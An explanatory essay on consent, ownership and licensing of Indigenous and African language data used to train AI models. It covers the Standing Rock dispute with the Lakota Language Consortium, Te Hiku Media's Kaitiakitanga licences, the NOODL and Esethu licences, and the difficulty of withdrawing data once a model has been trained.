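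An archive is in a stronger position. When New Zealand's public broadcaster agreed to let Te Hiku Media use its old recordings, it set conditions, which RNZ (2024) published. Te Hiku could make no money from the access, would get only material already broadcast without restrictions, and could reuse it only in ways the two had agreed. An archive can also give up some of its control. Indiana University is working with Nakota communities to return recordings it holds (BigEagle, 2026, *Nakota communities reclaim audio recordings housed at Indiana University*).

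Speakers tend to lose credit when researchers combine their words into a dataset. *LakotaBERT* (Parankusham, Rizk and Santosh, 2025) describes a small language model trained on about 105,000 lines of text in Lakota, a language of North and South Dakota, taken from a bilingual dictionary and websites. Its account of the data credits the sentences mostly to people from a list of districts, such as Pine Ridge and Standing Rock, but names no one and does not mention asking them for permission.

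### How value can leave without a breach

Suppose elders are paid $50 an hour to record 100 hours, for a total of $5,000, and agree to publication under an open licence that only requires users to credit the source. A company uses the recordings in a pronunciation course, names the dataset on a credits page, and sells 1,000 subscriptions at $60 a year, for $60,000 in annual revenue. The local school buys 100 of those subscriptions for $6,000 a year, which is more than the elders received in total.

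Nobody in this story has broken an agreement. The elders were paid, the publisher kept its promise and the company gave credit. The elders have no claim to any of the $60,000 unless the licence requires users to share their gains, as some newer licences do.

Te Hiku Media (2022) argued in a presentation that privileged groups may benefit more than others from open goods. An open dataset is free to everyone, but a company with engineers and powerful computers can do far more with it than a village school can. Te Hiku Media also compared putting Indigenous speech into Mozilla's Common Voice with putting artefacts into museums in the 18th century. The comparison is harsh on Common Voice, whose contributors volunteer, but it fits recordings uploaded by someone other than the speaker.

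Open licences cause a different problem when the publisher had no right to the material, because later users can follow the licence and still build on something the speakers never agreed to. Pine and the two Indigenous-language organisations warn that companies such as Meta obtain data without proper consent and then compound the harm by releasing their models openly.

### The Lakota Language Consortium

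The best-known dispute over such gains concerns Lakota and began before generative AI. The language has about 2,000 speakers, most of them elders. Jan Ullrich, a Czech linguist, discovered it through a dictionary in a Prague library and sympathised with the Lakota as another people with "a history of being colonized" (interview in The World, 2016). Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, neither of whom is Native, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit that produces dictionaries, textbooks and apps.

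The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe welcomed the work at first. Hauff writes in *Beyond Numbers, Colors, and Animals* that the tribe began collaborating with the consortium on classroom materials in 2006. Ullrich had begun working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder at Standing Rock who contributed to the dictionary.

The elders signed releases for their recordings. One from July 2007, quoted in the Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" the speaker's recordings. It covers future formats, versions "distorted in form" and use by any company acting with the consortium's permission. All ten releases in the court file have the same wording. According to the Tribe's complaint, the elders earned up to $50 an hour.

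The consortium then registered the copyright in its materials solely in its own name. According to *Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, tribal members must therefore ask the consortium for permission to use the materials, and it may charge them or refuse, even when the recording is of their own family. The consortium has repeatedly answered that it has not copyrighted the language itself. That is true, but a learner with no fluent relatives may have few ways to study the language without these materials.

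Delores Taken Alive died in 2020. Her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, asked for recordings of her voice, and he says Ullrich told him the consortium could not share them without a grant. "I'm sitting here grieving my grandmother," he told Schafer, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT. Ullrich may have been referring to the work of finding and copying one speaker's voice across years of tapes, but the consortium did not respond to Schafer's questions.

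Ray Taken Alive started posting daily lessons on Facebook and soon received a copyright notice. He told Schafer that he had made the lessons with local elders and used nothing from the consortium. However, a first-person account in the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty* describes making an online lesson from lesson 49 of the consortium's grammar book, on the grounds that the material belonged to the Lakota. If the notice was about that lesson, the consortium had a reasonable case under copyright law, but the notice would also be a good example of what the objectors were complaining about.

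In May 2022 the tribal council voted unanimously to ban the consortium and both founders from the reservation. In March 2023 the founders and the consortium's director at the time, Alex Fire Thunder, who is Oglala Lakota, filed an ethics complaint with South Dakota's education board against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal. They accused the couple of a malicious campaign of defamation. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe, where the consortium works with three schools, did not. In June the board let the couple keep their teaching licences. So the Lakota disagreed about the consortium, as they do about whether the language needs a standard form. *In Lakota Nation, people are asking*, an NPR episode by Cala (2024), covers the debate over a standard form.

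Standing Rock has since sued in its own tribal court. Six of its claims are for breach of contract, and the seventh is that the consortium violated the Tribe's 2015 Cultural Resource Code. The Code makes cultural resources found on tribal land the Tribe's property and bans their sale on the reservation. Its definition can include intangible resources that represent the language and oral history.

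On 15 May 2026 the consortium asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main arguments are:

- The Tribe's own law sets a six-year limit for civil claims, and the contract claims are older than that. The Tribe relies on an old English rule that time limits do not bind the sovereign. The consortium replies that the tribal statute covers "any civil action" and that modern courts often do not apply the rule to contracts.
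- The Code cannot apply to anything that happened before it existed.
- The speakers owned their words and chose to license them for money. If the Code covered such deals, members would need the council's permission to sell a written story, a film dubbed into Lakota or a painting of a named landscape.

The third argument matters most for consent, and it is strong. A council that controlled every story its members told for money would have far more power than most supporters of community governance want. The consortium proposes that the Code cover only works the Tribe already owns in some other way, such as by making or buying them, but there would then be little point in mentioning intangible resources. A court could instead distinguish between a member selling her own work and an outside organisation gathering many members' speech into the main set of teaching materials. No ruling appears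 to have been published.

In October 2022, after the ban, the consortium sent the Tribe the 12 recordings at issue with a free and irrevocable licence to use them. It promises on its website that the tribes will own all its language data. By late 2024 Ullrich was the only non-Native member of its board. Its current director, Sacheen Whitetail Cross, previously managed education for the Standing Rock Tribe, according to Buffalo's Fire. But the licence to the 12 recordings falls short of ownership and does not cover the dictionary or the textbooks.

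People still cite the case partly because its releases allowed a voice to be used in any future format and in distorted form. That permission could plausibly cover training a synthetic voice, although nobody who signed in 2007 would have pictured one. There is no sign that the consortium has done this. The dispute is also a warning about projects that begin with goodwill on both sides. The elders were willing, the organisation was a nonprofit and the Tribe was a partner, yet the Tribe ended up in court over recordings of its elders. Native America Calling's *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022) called the dispute "a cautionary tale for tribes working with outsiders".

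### Offers for Māori speech

Te Hiku Media avoided this position by refusing to sell. Lionbridge's US$45 an hour is the only price on public record for Māori speech. At that rate, the nearly 400 hours of speech behind Te Hiku's first recogniser would have cost about $18,000, or $36,000 if each paid hour produced only half an hour of usable audio. By 2022, Te Hiku had received $15 million in funding. Te Hiku also had to pay for staff, software and computers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that speakers' fees would be a small part of a developer's costs.

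Lionbridge said in 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) that technology often ignored minority languages, that its own work mattered for the future of te reo Māori, and that it was completely opposed to cultural appropriation. Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones doubted that the company understood or cared about Māori customary principles. His main objection was that American companies wanted to translate apps into Indigenous languages "and sell that back".

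Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that other technology companies tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data after it built its recogniser. Te Hiku refused them too, and neither side has published the amounts. Jones said that these companies' predecessors in power had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". He was objecting to Māori having to pay outsiders to use a language that earlier outsiders had taken from them.

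Te Hiku had also learned to be careful from an earlier project. In 2017 a Māori Language Week campaign by the Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app that would help people pronounce them. Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) reports that Google then told its partners that its voice software could not recognise Māori and that it could not deliver the tool. The public had done the work, but no company profited from the app because it was never delivered.

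Jones's prediction has come partly true. OpenAI charges subscribers for a chatbot that writes good Māori, but it also writes dozens of other languages, and Māori speakers pay the same price as everyone else. It would be hard to say how much of that price is for Māori. OpenAI released Whisper for free, so there is no sales revenue to share.

### Is data like land?

Scholars sometimes call this pattern data colonialism, comparing companies' collection of data with colonial powers' seizure of land and resources. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review in the journal AI and Society, uses the idea to compare AI initiatives for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It examines how government projects and partnerships with large technology companies handled consent, ownership, cultural representation and the extraction of data. It finds both good practices and ethical failures,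 and concludes that communities need real power over a project and that developers must follow Indigenous data sovereignty closely.

The review is useful because it covers four very different cases. Irish has state support, and Guaraní is an everyday language for much of Paraguay's population, so neither community is in Haida's position. A government project is accountable to voters, at least in principle, while a company is accountable to its owners, but a government can still ignore speakers who are a minority of voters. Comparing such different cases can identify arrangements that work badly, but it can't establish how much money or control a typical community loses.

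At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig compared AI companies' use of Indigenous data to the colonial taking of land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Her argument starts from the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed lands they had "discovered". In New Zealand, colonists surveyed and mapped Māori land, then took it, and its value went elsewhere. Craig argues that communities now hand over their knowledge to AI companies, which make money from it and then "sell it back to our own people" with a promise to explain their own knowledge and ancestry to them.

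Craig would treat information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own, with a life force, a genealogy and sacred restrictions. People at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

Copying a family's stories differs from taking its field, because the family can still tell the stories. Craig's argument therefore works better for control and income than for the knowledge itself. If a company's chatbot becomes the usual place to ask about a family's ancestry, relatives lose much of their say over who hears what. They also lose the chance to be the first to offer a paid service. Craig gives no figures for what companies earn from Māori knowledge, so the argument about income is a reasonable fear about where the money will go.

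### Costs that do not appear in a budget

Many communities have only a few fluent speakers, all of them old. Trosterud and colleagues point out that these speakers have limited time left for language work, and think it should be used according to the community's interests. They consider it bad practice to spend it on questions that interest only theoretical linguists, on closed materials for commercial e-learning companies, or on platforms that soon go out of date. Recording stories is better, because it preserves both the language and an account of traditional life.

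Trosterud and colleagues' argument is persuasive, but they give no records of how many hours of speakers' time AI projects have used. For example, if six speakers can each manage three hours a week, they have about 900 hours a year between them. A developer who needed 300 hours for recording and checking would take a third of that.

In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can now build models for small languages faster than competent people can test them, and that those people often work for little or nothing. Marivate, who works on African languages at the University of Pretoria and the company Lelapa AI, reviewed selected papers and didn't survey the workers. The claim about underpayment is therefore an informed judgement, not a finding based on total hours or lost wages.

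The shortage of testing is better documented. Of 2,144 African languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, but fewer than 80 appear in any of the benchmarks that Marivate counted, so more than 70 have speech recognition but are missing from those benchmarks. A community can also lose value without any company extracting it. Marivate describes African-language material that sits unused in archives because nobody has digitised it properly.

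The complaint about diverted funding is the hardest to test. Pine and the two organisations say that companies exaggerate what AI can do for Indigenous languages, and that this draws money and attention away from the steady community work that keeps a language in use, but they give no figures. *Speaking Authorship* says that the Lakota consortium used millions of dollars in federal grants that could have gone to Indigenous-led groups, but nobody knows whether those groups would have got the money. Much of Te Hiku's funding was for data science, so it could not simply have gone to preschools. A proper study would follow the same funders over several years and check whether teaching grants fell as technology grants rose.

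Pine and the two organisations also object to the energy and water that AI uses, and to the loss of Indigenous land to hydroelectric dams in Quebec, where much of Canada's AI computing takes place. Training a small model takes very little energy. *LakotaBERT* took about 10 hours to train on one graphics processor, which would use roughly four kilowatt-hours, about as much as a load or two in an electric clothes dryer. The largest models use far more, but their developers would train them with or without Lakota data.

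### What outsiders contribute

Parankusham and colleagues report that the consortium's materials have helped more than 20,000 students in over 60 school systems since 2004. SDPB (2016) reported that the consortium's summer institute offered about 30 classes for little more than a registration fee. Its latest dictionary came with a free app that plays recorded speech, according to Indian Gaming's *Largest Native American Dictionary, New Lakota Dictionary, Unveiled*. These numbers don't show how many students became fluent, but families who can hear Lakota on a phone for free still benefit, whoever owns the copyright.

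Large companies also pay for work that few communities could afford. Te Hiku built its speech recogniser with a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Lee's post on Nvidia's blog, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Meta paid speakers to record for Omnilingual ASR and gave the models away.

A project on old Lakota documents is the best example of a community benefiting. In *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested software for turning scanned pages into text, a slow step for Standing Rock's online archive and similar projects. They trained GLM-OCR, a small model that anyone can download, to correct its own first attempts, using about 35 hand-transcribed pages. Its character error rate fell from 17.1% to 3.9%, and nine pages were enough for most of that improvement. Transkribus, the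 commercial tool that the community's transcribers currently use, had an error rate of 12.2% after similar training.

The researchers chose models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so users would not have to send documents to a company. This was possible partly because GLM-OCR is an open model. They also did not publish the page images or transcripts, in keeping with the CARE principles and their discussions with community partners.

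However, the error rate nearly doubled when software, rather than a person, divided the pages into lines. Wright and colleagues also deliberately left some jobs to people. Translating a text and glossing it word by word are good practice for learners, so automating them could save time but leave the community worse off.

Finally, there may be little money to share. If 1,000 people, half as many as speak Lakota, paid $60 a year for a course, it would bring in $60,000, which might not cover one engineer's salary. Te Hiku said in 2022 that large technology companies had not yet seen an economic opportunity in Māori, which was why it had to build its own models. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that these companies will make a fortune from the language. A company could still benefit in other ways, such as by advertising how many languages it supports, but a community that bargains only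 for a percentage of sales may receive very little.

### Capture without profit

The Lakota dispute suggests that outsiders can capture the benefits of a language without making a profit, and that what they control can matter more than what they earn. If the consortium had given every book away, families would no longer have had to pay, but Ray Taken Alive would still have needed permission to adapt a lesson, and the consortium would still have decided which recordings to release. By contrast, if a tribe sold a language course at a profit through its own company, with the speakers' agreement, outsiders would have captured nothing.

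That control can extend to spelling. Linguists and community members have written Lakota in more than ten spelling systems over the past century or so. The text used to train *LakotaBERT* is mostly in the system the consortium developed. A model trained on this text will tend to use the same spelling, and learners who use the model may come to see their grandparents' spelling as wrong. Nobody earns anything from this, and a shared spelling has advantages for schools, so the complaint is about who chose the system.

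Outsiders can also take credit without making money. The researchers who called their unauthorised use of an Algonquian dictionary a "collaboration" apparently wanted a conference paper. A publication can lead to a job or a grant for an academic, while the speakers whose sentences made it possible may not even appear in the acknowledgements.

*Speaking Authorship* proposes changing American copyright law to give tribes more control over materials about their languages. Courts would presume that a tribe is a joint author of any materials by a non-Indigenous person that document or teach its language. Joint authors can normally each use a work without the other's permission, so Standing Rock could have printed its own copies of the textbooks. But each can normally also license the work to others if they share the profits. The tribe would have received a share of any income, but it could not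 have stopped the consortium from licensing the textbooks to an AI company.

The Lakota Language Reclamation Project asks for much more. It wants the language to be open to all Lakota and Dakota people, and outsiders to copyright nothing in it without written consent from all seven Council Fires, the historic divisions of the wider nation. The Oglala and Standing Rock tribes have treated the consortium so differently that such consent might never come. A developer could more realistically offer each community copies of its own recordings from the start, with the right to teach from them and adapt them. The company would lose almost no sales, and Ray Taken Alive would not have had to ask for recordings of his grandmother's voice.

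## Licences, access rules and control over trained models

Several Indigenous and African groups have written licences intended to leave control of language data with the people who supplied it. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) quotes a 17th-century English judge who explained that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". So if a country's law already lets a company train on a text without permission, the company can ignore a licence's conditions unless it has accepted them in a contract.

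### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licences

*Kaitiakitanga* is a Māori word for something close to guardianship. Te Hiku Media, a station set up by the tribes of New Zealand's far north, has written a separate Kaitiakitanga licence for each of its tools. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface that lets other people's software use the station's speech recognition. The licence puts the data, the models made from it and the tools built on both under the station's guardianship. Te Hiku may grant access to applicants whose intentions fit Māori customs and values.

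*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that users of Te Hiku's interface must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora, to mine Māori data, or for anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The last prohibition lets Te Hiku object to uses nobody has thought of yet, but a judge could find it hard to apply.

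The guardian of a recording depends on which tool a speaker uses. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers Kaituhi, a tool that uses the Papa Reo interface. A tribal organisation that uploads an interview remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, makes Te Hiku Media the guardian of the data that users share. A speaker from another region might prefer her own tribe to have that role, so she has reason to check the terms before she records anything.

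Te Hiku describes these as living licences that it will change as needed. It can add a rule about cloned voices, for example, but a partner who signed two years ago may be unsure which version applies. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to copy the text. A New Zealand government lab obtained approval and made the licence its default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab embeds the licence wording in its images, reports and videos so that the conditions stay with them.

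### The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License

Okorie and Omino created the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) with other researchers in 2024, and received funding from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta. They explain the need for it with a story, based on conversations with African researchers, in which equal access favours the user with the most resources. Four friends and their collaborators build a dataset covering 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that gives up all rights. A global company then turns the data into a translation tool and charges more than the schools and start-ups behind the project can afford.

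NOODL therefore sets different terms for users in developing and high-income countries. People in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use, change and share the data for free. They must credit its makers and share any adapted version on the same terms. Before they start, users in high-income countries must also give the dataset's provider a payment or some other benefit, such as access to computers, training, or a share in the work of building the product. The provider decides what to ask for.

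CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, helped develop the Nwulite Obodo licence. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains that users who break the terms automatically lose their permission, but can get it back by correcting the breach within 30 days. CIPIT also offers a "split sheet" on which everyone who works on a dataset can record their contribution and percentage share at the start.

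Accounts of the licence differ on whether users may sell products made with the data. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries, so a Kenyan start-up could not sell a Dholuo app in Kenya. This would spare speakers from paying for tools made from their own words, but deny local start-ups their most obvious customers. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. Before building a product, a start-up should get a written answer from the dataset's provider about where it may sell it.

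A user's country is also a poor guide to the user's wealth. As Tarkowski points out, Chinese companies do not owe the benefit, although some are among the world's largest AI developers. If China became a high-income country, its companies would have a five-year grace period. The same rule would work badly for many endangered languages. If the Haida released recordings under NOODL, a technology company in Beijing could use them for free, while a Māori radio station would have to offer something in return.

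By April 2026 only one dataset had used the NOODL licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with 5 million speakers. CIPIT's *NOODL* dates the licence's use at Maseno University to 2025. People who had helped make the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves. Many other researchers cannot choose, because funders often require CC0.

### The Esethu licence

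*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a licence inspired by NOODL and the Māori licences. It was released with 10 hours of speech in isiXhosa, an official language of South Africa with about 8 million native speakers. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Businesses must pay for a separate commercial licence, but the data's owners waive the fee for African businesses.

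A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. Under this wording, a foreign company's subsidiary with its own head office in Nairobi might avoid the fee.

The commercial agreement requires the owners to spend all the proceeds on new data in isiXhosa or other African languages. This gives speakers more paid work, but it doesn't let them spend the money on a school instead. The agreement also doesn't require a vote of isiXhosa speakers before a sale. Businesses apply to a "data partner", and the dataset's curators remain its stewards.

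Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's production cost and grows by 20% each quarter. On those figures alone, a year's income would be about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The projection must depend on something else, such as many more paying customers, and a community shouldn't plan its budget around it.

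### Labels and a platform

Traditional Knowledge Labels are digital tags that a community attaches to cultural material in a museum, library or database. They show where the material came from and how the community wants it treated. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings of their ancestors made in 1890 and now in the Library of Congress. A related set of labels for biological data includes one for material in which several communities have an interest. That label would also be useful for a language that three nations share.

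The labels have no legal force, as Kukutai acknowledges. They help librarians and researchers who want to do the right thing but do not know what it is. A program that copies only the audio would probably leave the label behind.

The Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts the Dholuo recordings, is a platform where people can share AI datasets without giving up ownership or control. Tarkowski groups it with other projects that deliberately add "friction" to sharing, such as a requirement to contact the owners. This requirement is useful because a company that has to write to a community learns that the community exists and has views.

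### What each instrument covers

In this table, "yes" means that the instrument has a rule about the act, whether or not it permits it.

| Instrument | Copying data | Training | Releasing weights | Generating output | Earning money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo and Kaituhi) | Yes | Yes, including a ban on using Kaituhi to build Māori models | In principle, since guardianship extends to models | Partly, through bans such as the one on surveillance | Only through general principles |
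| NOODL | Yes | Yes, as a use of the data | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, through benefits from high-income countries |
| Esethu | Yes | Yes, free for research | Unclear | No specific rule | Yes, through fees |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | As a request | As a request | As a request | As a request | As a request |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Depends on the dataset's terms | Depends on the dataset's terms | Depends on the dataset's terms | Depends on the dataset's terms | Depends on the dataset's terms |

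The rules are clearest on copying and money, which licences have long dealt with, and weakest on what happens to a trained model. NOODL's sharing conditions apply to "adapted material", meaning something derived from the data in a way that needs the provider's permission. A corrected transcript clearly qualifies, but lawyers disagree about whether a file of model weights does, which contains no recognisable sentence from the corpus.

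Rajab and colleagues on the Esethu team fine-tuned Massively Multilingual Speech, the Meta model built from Bible readings, on their isiXhosa recordings and published three models. A foreign business could download one of these without using the dataset itself. The ban on commercial use applies to the model if it counts as an adaptation of the dataset. Otherwise, the business might avoid the fee that was supposed to pay for more recordings. The team could have removed this doubt by adding a sentence about model weights to the licence.

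Under NOODL, a dataset's provider does not license privacy and publicity rights but agrees not to use them to block uses that the licence allows. If the dataset contains recordings of speech, this could make it harder for the provider to object when somebody builds a synthetic voice from them. The speakers may have rights of their own, depending on where they live, but a community that cares about how voices are used should address this explicitly.

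Communities can write such clauses. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations representing people with dwarfism and people with vision impairments, each with a set of 400 photographs for AI training. After a webinar on copyright and data governance, the organisations adapted Creative Commons clauses, adding restrictions on particular sectors and commitments to respectful representation. They could say what they wanted fairly easily but remained worried about how anyone would monitor compliance.

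### Why consent is hard to withdraw after training

Suppose a woman lets a company train a model on recordings of her stories, then changes her mind a year later. The company can delete the recordings the same day, which keeps them out of the next training run. But deleting them doesn't remove their influence on the existing model, and the company can't recall any weights it has already published.

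The licences do little to help a provider that regrets sharing data. NOODL's permission is irrevocable for users in developing countries who keep to its terms, so the provider can withdraw it from those users only if they break the terms. The Creative Commons licence that Esethu uses for research is also irrevocable. Researchers need some security, since they may spend years working on a dataset that its owner could otherwise withdraw at any time. But neither licence provides the continued consent that the First Peoples' Cultural Council and its partners ask for.

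Some researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It is difficult to show that this has worked. A model that stops writing Māori may have lost what it learned from Māori text, or it may only have learned not to write the language, in which case a little fine-tuning could bring it back. A whole language is also harder to remove than one document, because its traces overlap with place names, borrowed words and related languages such as Hawaiian.

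Nobody has shown convincingly that a developer can remove one language's influence from a large model without retraining it. Retraining Whisper without Māori would also be difficult, because OpenAI would first have to find all the Māori in its data, and the software that labels languages makes mistakes.

Withdrawal is more realistic for a small model such as *LakotaBERT*, which its developers could plausibly retrain whenever somebody pulled out. Developers can also keep a language in a separate part of the model. Massively Multilingual Speech does this with adapters, small sets of weights added for each language. Deleting the isiXhosa adapter would remove what the model learned from fine-tuning on isiXhosa but leave the shared part of the model unchanged.

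Another option is to keep the weights private and let people use the model through an interface like Papa Reo. Whoever runs the interface can correct the model, block certain requests or cut off a user who breaks the rules. This gives a community more practical control than a strict licence on a file that anyone can download.

A consent form should explain all this to the speaker before she records. In an honest form, the developer might promise to leave her recordings out of every model trained after she withdraws and to stop offering any synthetic copy of her voice within a week, but admit that it can do nothing about copies already published. If she finds that unacceptable, she can refuse before any recordings are made.

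### Governing the model as well as the data

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) argues that communities of artists have learned to control their data but not the models trained on it. It distinguishes three layers: storage (who holds the files), circulation (the terms on which files move) and learning (who may train a model, and who controls the result). Artists' cooperatives already govern storage and circulation, but in the learning layer contributors can agree to training and then have little say afterwards.

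One example is a dataset of singing by 15 British choirs, made for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. The choirs consented to AI training, and the project appointed a data steward and took legal advice. But the choirs don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes. In another case, members of an artists' cooperative can withdraw their work from its archive, but they have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a trained model.

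Perry and colleagues also warn about federated learning, which companies present as a way to protect privacy. Each participant's computer trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them into one model. A company could offer this to three nations that share a language and truthfully promise that no recording would leave their offices. Each nation would keep possession of its recordings, as OCAP requires, but the company would own a model of their language. The nations would do better to run the central server themselves, or to take part only if they jointly own the model.

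The argument applies to languages at least as well as to art, because an artist whose style a model has copied can still make new work, while a community with ten elderly speakers may be recording the last material it will ever have. But controlling a model means maintaining a server, answering requests and reading contracts, and in a small nation the person who does this may also be the language teacher. Perry and colleagues point out that unpaid work of this kind falls to whoever has the capacity.

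### The First Peoples' Cultural Council's ten questions

The 2026 guidance note by Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project gives communities advice they can use before they have any control over a model. It tells them not to rush into partnerships with AI companies and to decide first what they want the technology for. They should check who is asking for data, publish terms of use, protect their websites against scraping and consider taking some material offline. The note also advises companies not to release data or models openly without clear consent from a community's language authority.

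A password that stops scrapers from collecting a community's material may also stop a grandson in another city from hearing a story. The community could keep its beginners' lessons public and restrict only long recordings with transcripts, which are the most useful for training.

The note also includes ten questions for technology companies, which in shortened form are:

1. What do you intend to build, and how do you get consent before you build and publish it?
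2. Where did your data come from, and how do you treat material that people consider public domain?
3. Given Meta's failure to consult speakers, what are your own rules for finding data and publishing models?
4. How do your policies fit with OCAP, CARE and FAIR (a set of principles for making data easy to find and reuse)?
5. Are your relationships with communities lasting ones or short projects?
6. Do qualified speakers test your models before release, and have they the authority to do so?
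7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
8. How do you stop poor models from being released, and how do you respond to objections?
9. Do you pay communities adequately and share the benefits fairly?
10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why are you interested in them?

The note, last revised in June 2026, records no replies from companies. Companies have partly answered some of the questions elsewhere. Meta named the websites that supplied its Bible recordings, and it paid speakers for some of the data in Omnilingual ASR. OpenAI's paper on Whisper did not name its data sources.

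A company could answer most of the questions by stating good intentions, so a community should also ask for evidence, such as a blank consent form and the name of the person who can stop a release. The community should ask before it hands over any data, while the company still needs something from it. The list also lacks a direct question about withdrawal, so communities could add an eleventh: "If we withdraw, what will you do with the model?"

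### An incubator for data commons

A community that wants to set its own terms may need training and money. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that works on data governance, brought together Indigenous leaders, companies, foundations and researchers in New York. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that they mainly discussed data commons, arrangements in which communities jointly decide who may use their linguistic and cultural data and on what conditions.

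The work continues in the New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures, through which the GovLab's Open Data Policy Lab trains and mentors five or six Indigenous-led projects online for six months. The programme is not a binding framework and does not oblige Microsoft to ask anyone's permission. AIthropology Lab also sees a difficulty in a technology company helping to convene the discussion of how communities should set terms for such companies.

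Still, Microsoft did not answer the Mapuche elders' letter in 2005, so a meeting with Indigenous leaders is some progress. Whether it leads to anything will depend mostly on what happens after the six months, when the projects will still have to pay for servers and answer requests. UNESCO itself says that such projects need sustained support.

### Who could sue

There is no known court case in which anyone has enforced one of these licences. The chances of success would depend on the instrument.

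Te Hiku has the simplest claim. If a company signed the Papa Reo agreement and then used the interface to build a Māori corpus, Te Hiku could sue it for breach of contract. The agreement would not bind a second company that received the corpus from the first, so Te Hiku would need to rely on copyright or some other law.

A dataset's provider could sue a company under NOODL, arguing that the company's permission had ended and that any further use infringed the provider's rights. A Kenyan university might have to do this in an American court. It would also have to show what it lost, which is difficult when the licence is free for most users. Even if caught, the company could get its permission back by providing the benefit within 30 days, so it would have little to lose by withholding the benefit until someone noticed.

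Proving that a company used the data could be harder still, since most developers keep their training data secret. Mapmakers used to draw streets that did not exist to catch people who copied their maps. A dataset's owner could do something similar by adding a few invented people's names, which would do no harm, unlike made-up words in an endangered language. If a model correctly completed a sentence about one of these people, that would be good evidence that its developer had used the dataset. Okorie and Omino admit that a dataset's owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, and want governments to set and enforce a standard for all AI developers.

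Privacy law does little to help communities because it mostly protects individuals. Choksi and colleagues note that people in Europe have a legal right to have their personal data erased but cannot transfer that right to a trustee acting for a group, so each speaker would have to make her own request. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

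The licences can still affect what people do. A large company's lawyers may prefer to avoid a dataset with unusual conditions, and a university or journal can insist that its researchers follow them. These pressures work best on people who already care about permission. The European linguists accepted a refusal when they asked to study Algonquian verbs, but the computer scientists had already ignored a refusal when they took the dictionary's sentences.

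### Closed data and research

A scientific result is more believable if other people can repeat it, and they usually need the data. Te Hiku's test set is private, so outsiders cannot repeat results measured on it. Rajab and colleagues criticise privately owned datasets in general because outsiders cannot validate them. Restrictions also make it harder to combine data. NOODL and Esethu both require adapted versions to keep similar terms, so a researcher who merged Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings might be unable to satisfy both licences.

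Supporters of open data told NOODL's creators that the licence would "enclose the commons", meaning that it would fence off something everyone should share. Omino replied that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Tarkowski also rejects the criticism, because anyone can use the data and only the conditions differ. That answer is fair for a company that can afford the benefit, but less satisfactory for a student in Portugal who has to negotiate with a provider in Kenya before checking a published result. An exemption for people who only want to replicate a study would help.

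Restrictive terms can also make more data available. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, spoken in Namibia, with English translations. The team never released the sentences because it could find no licence that would benefit the people who had made them. Without restrictive terms, a community in that position would often have no public dataset. But Marivate points out that such arrangements take time and trust to set up, which slows the growth of the field.

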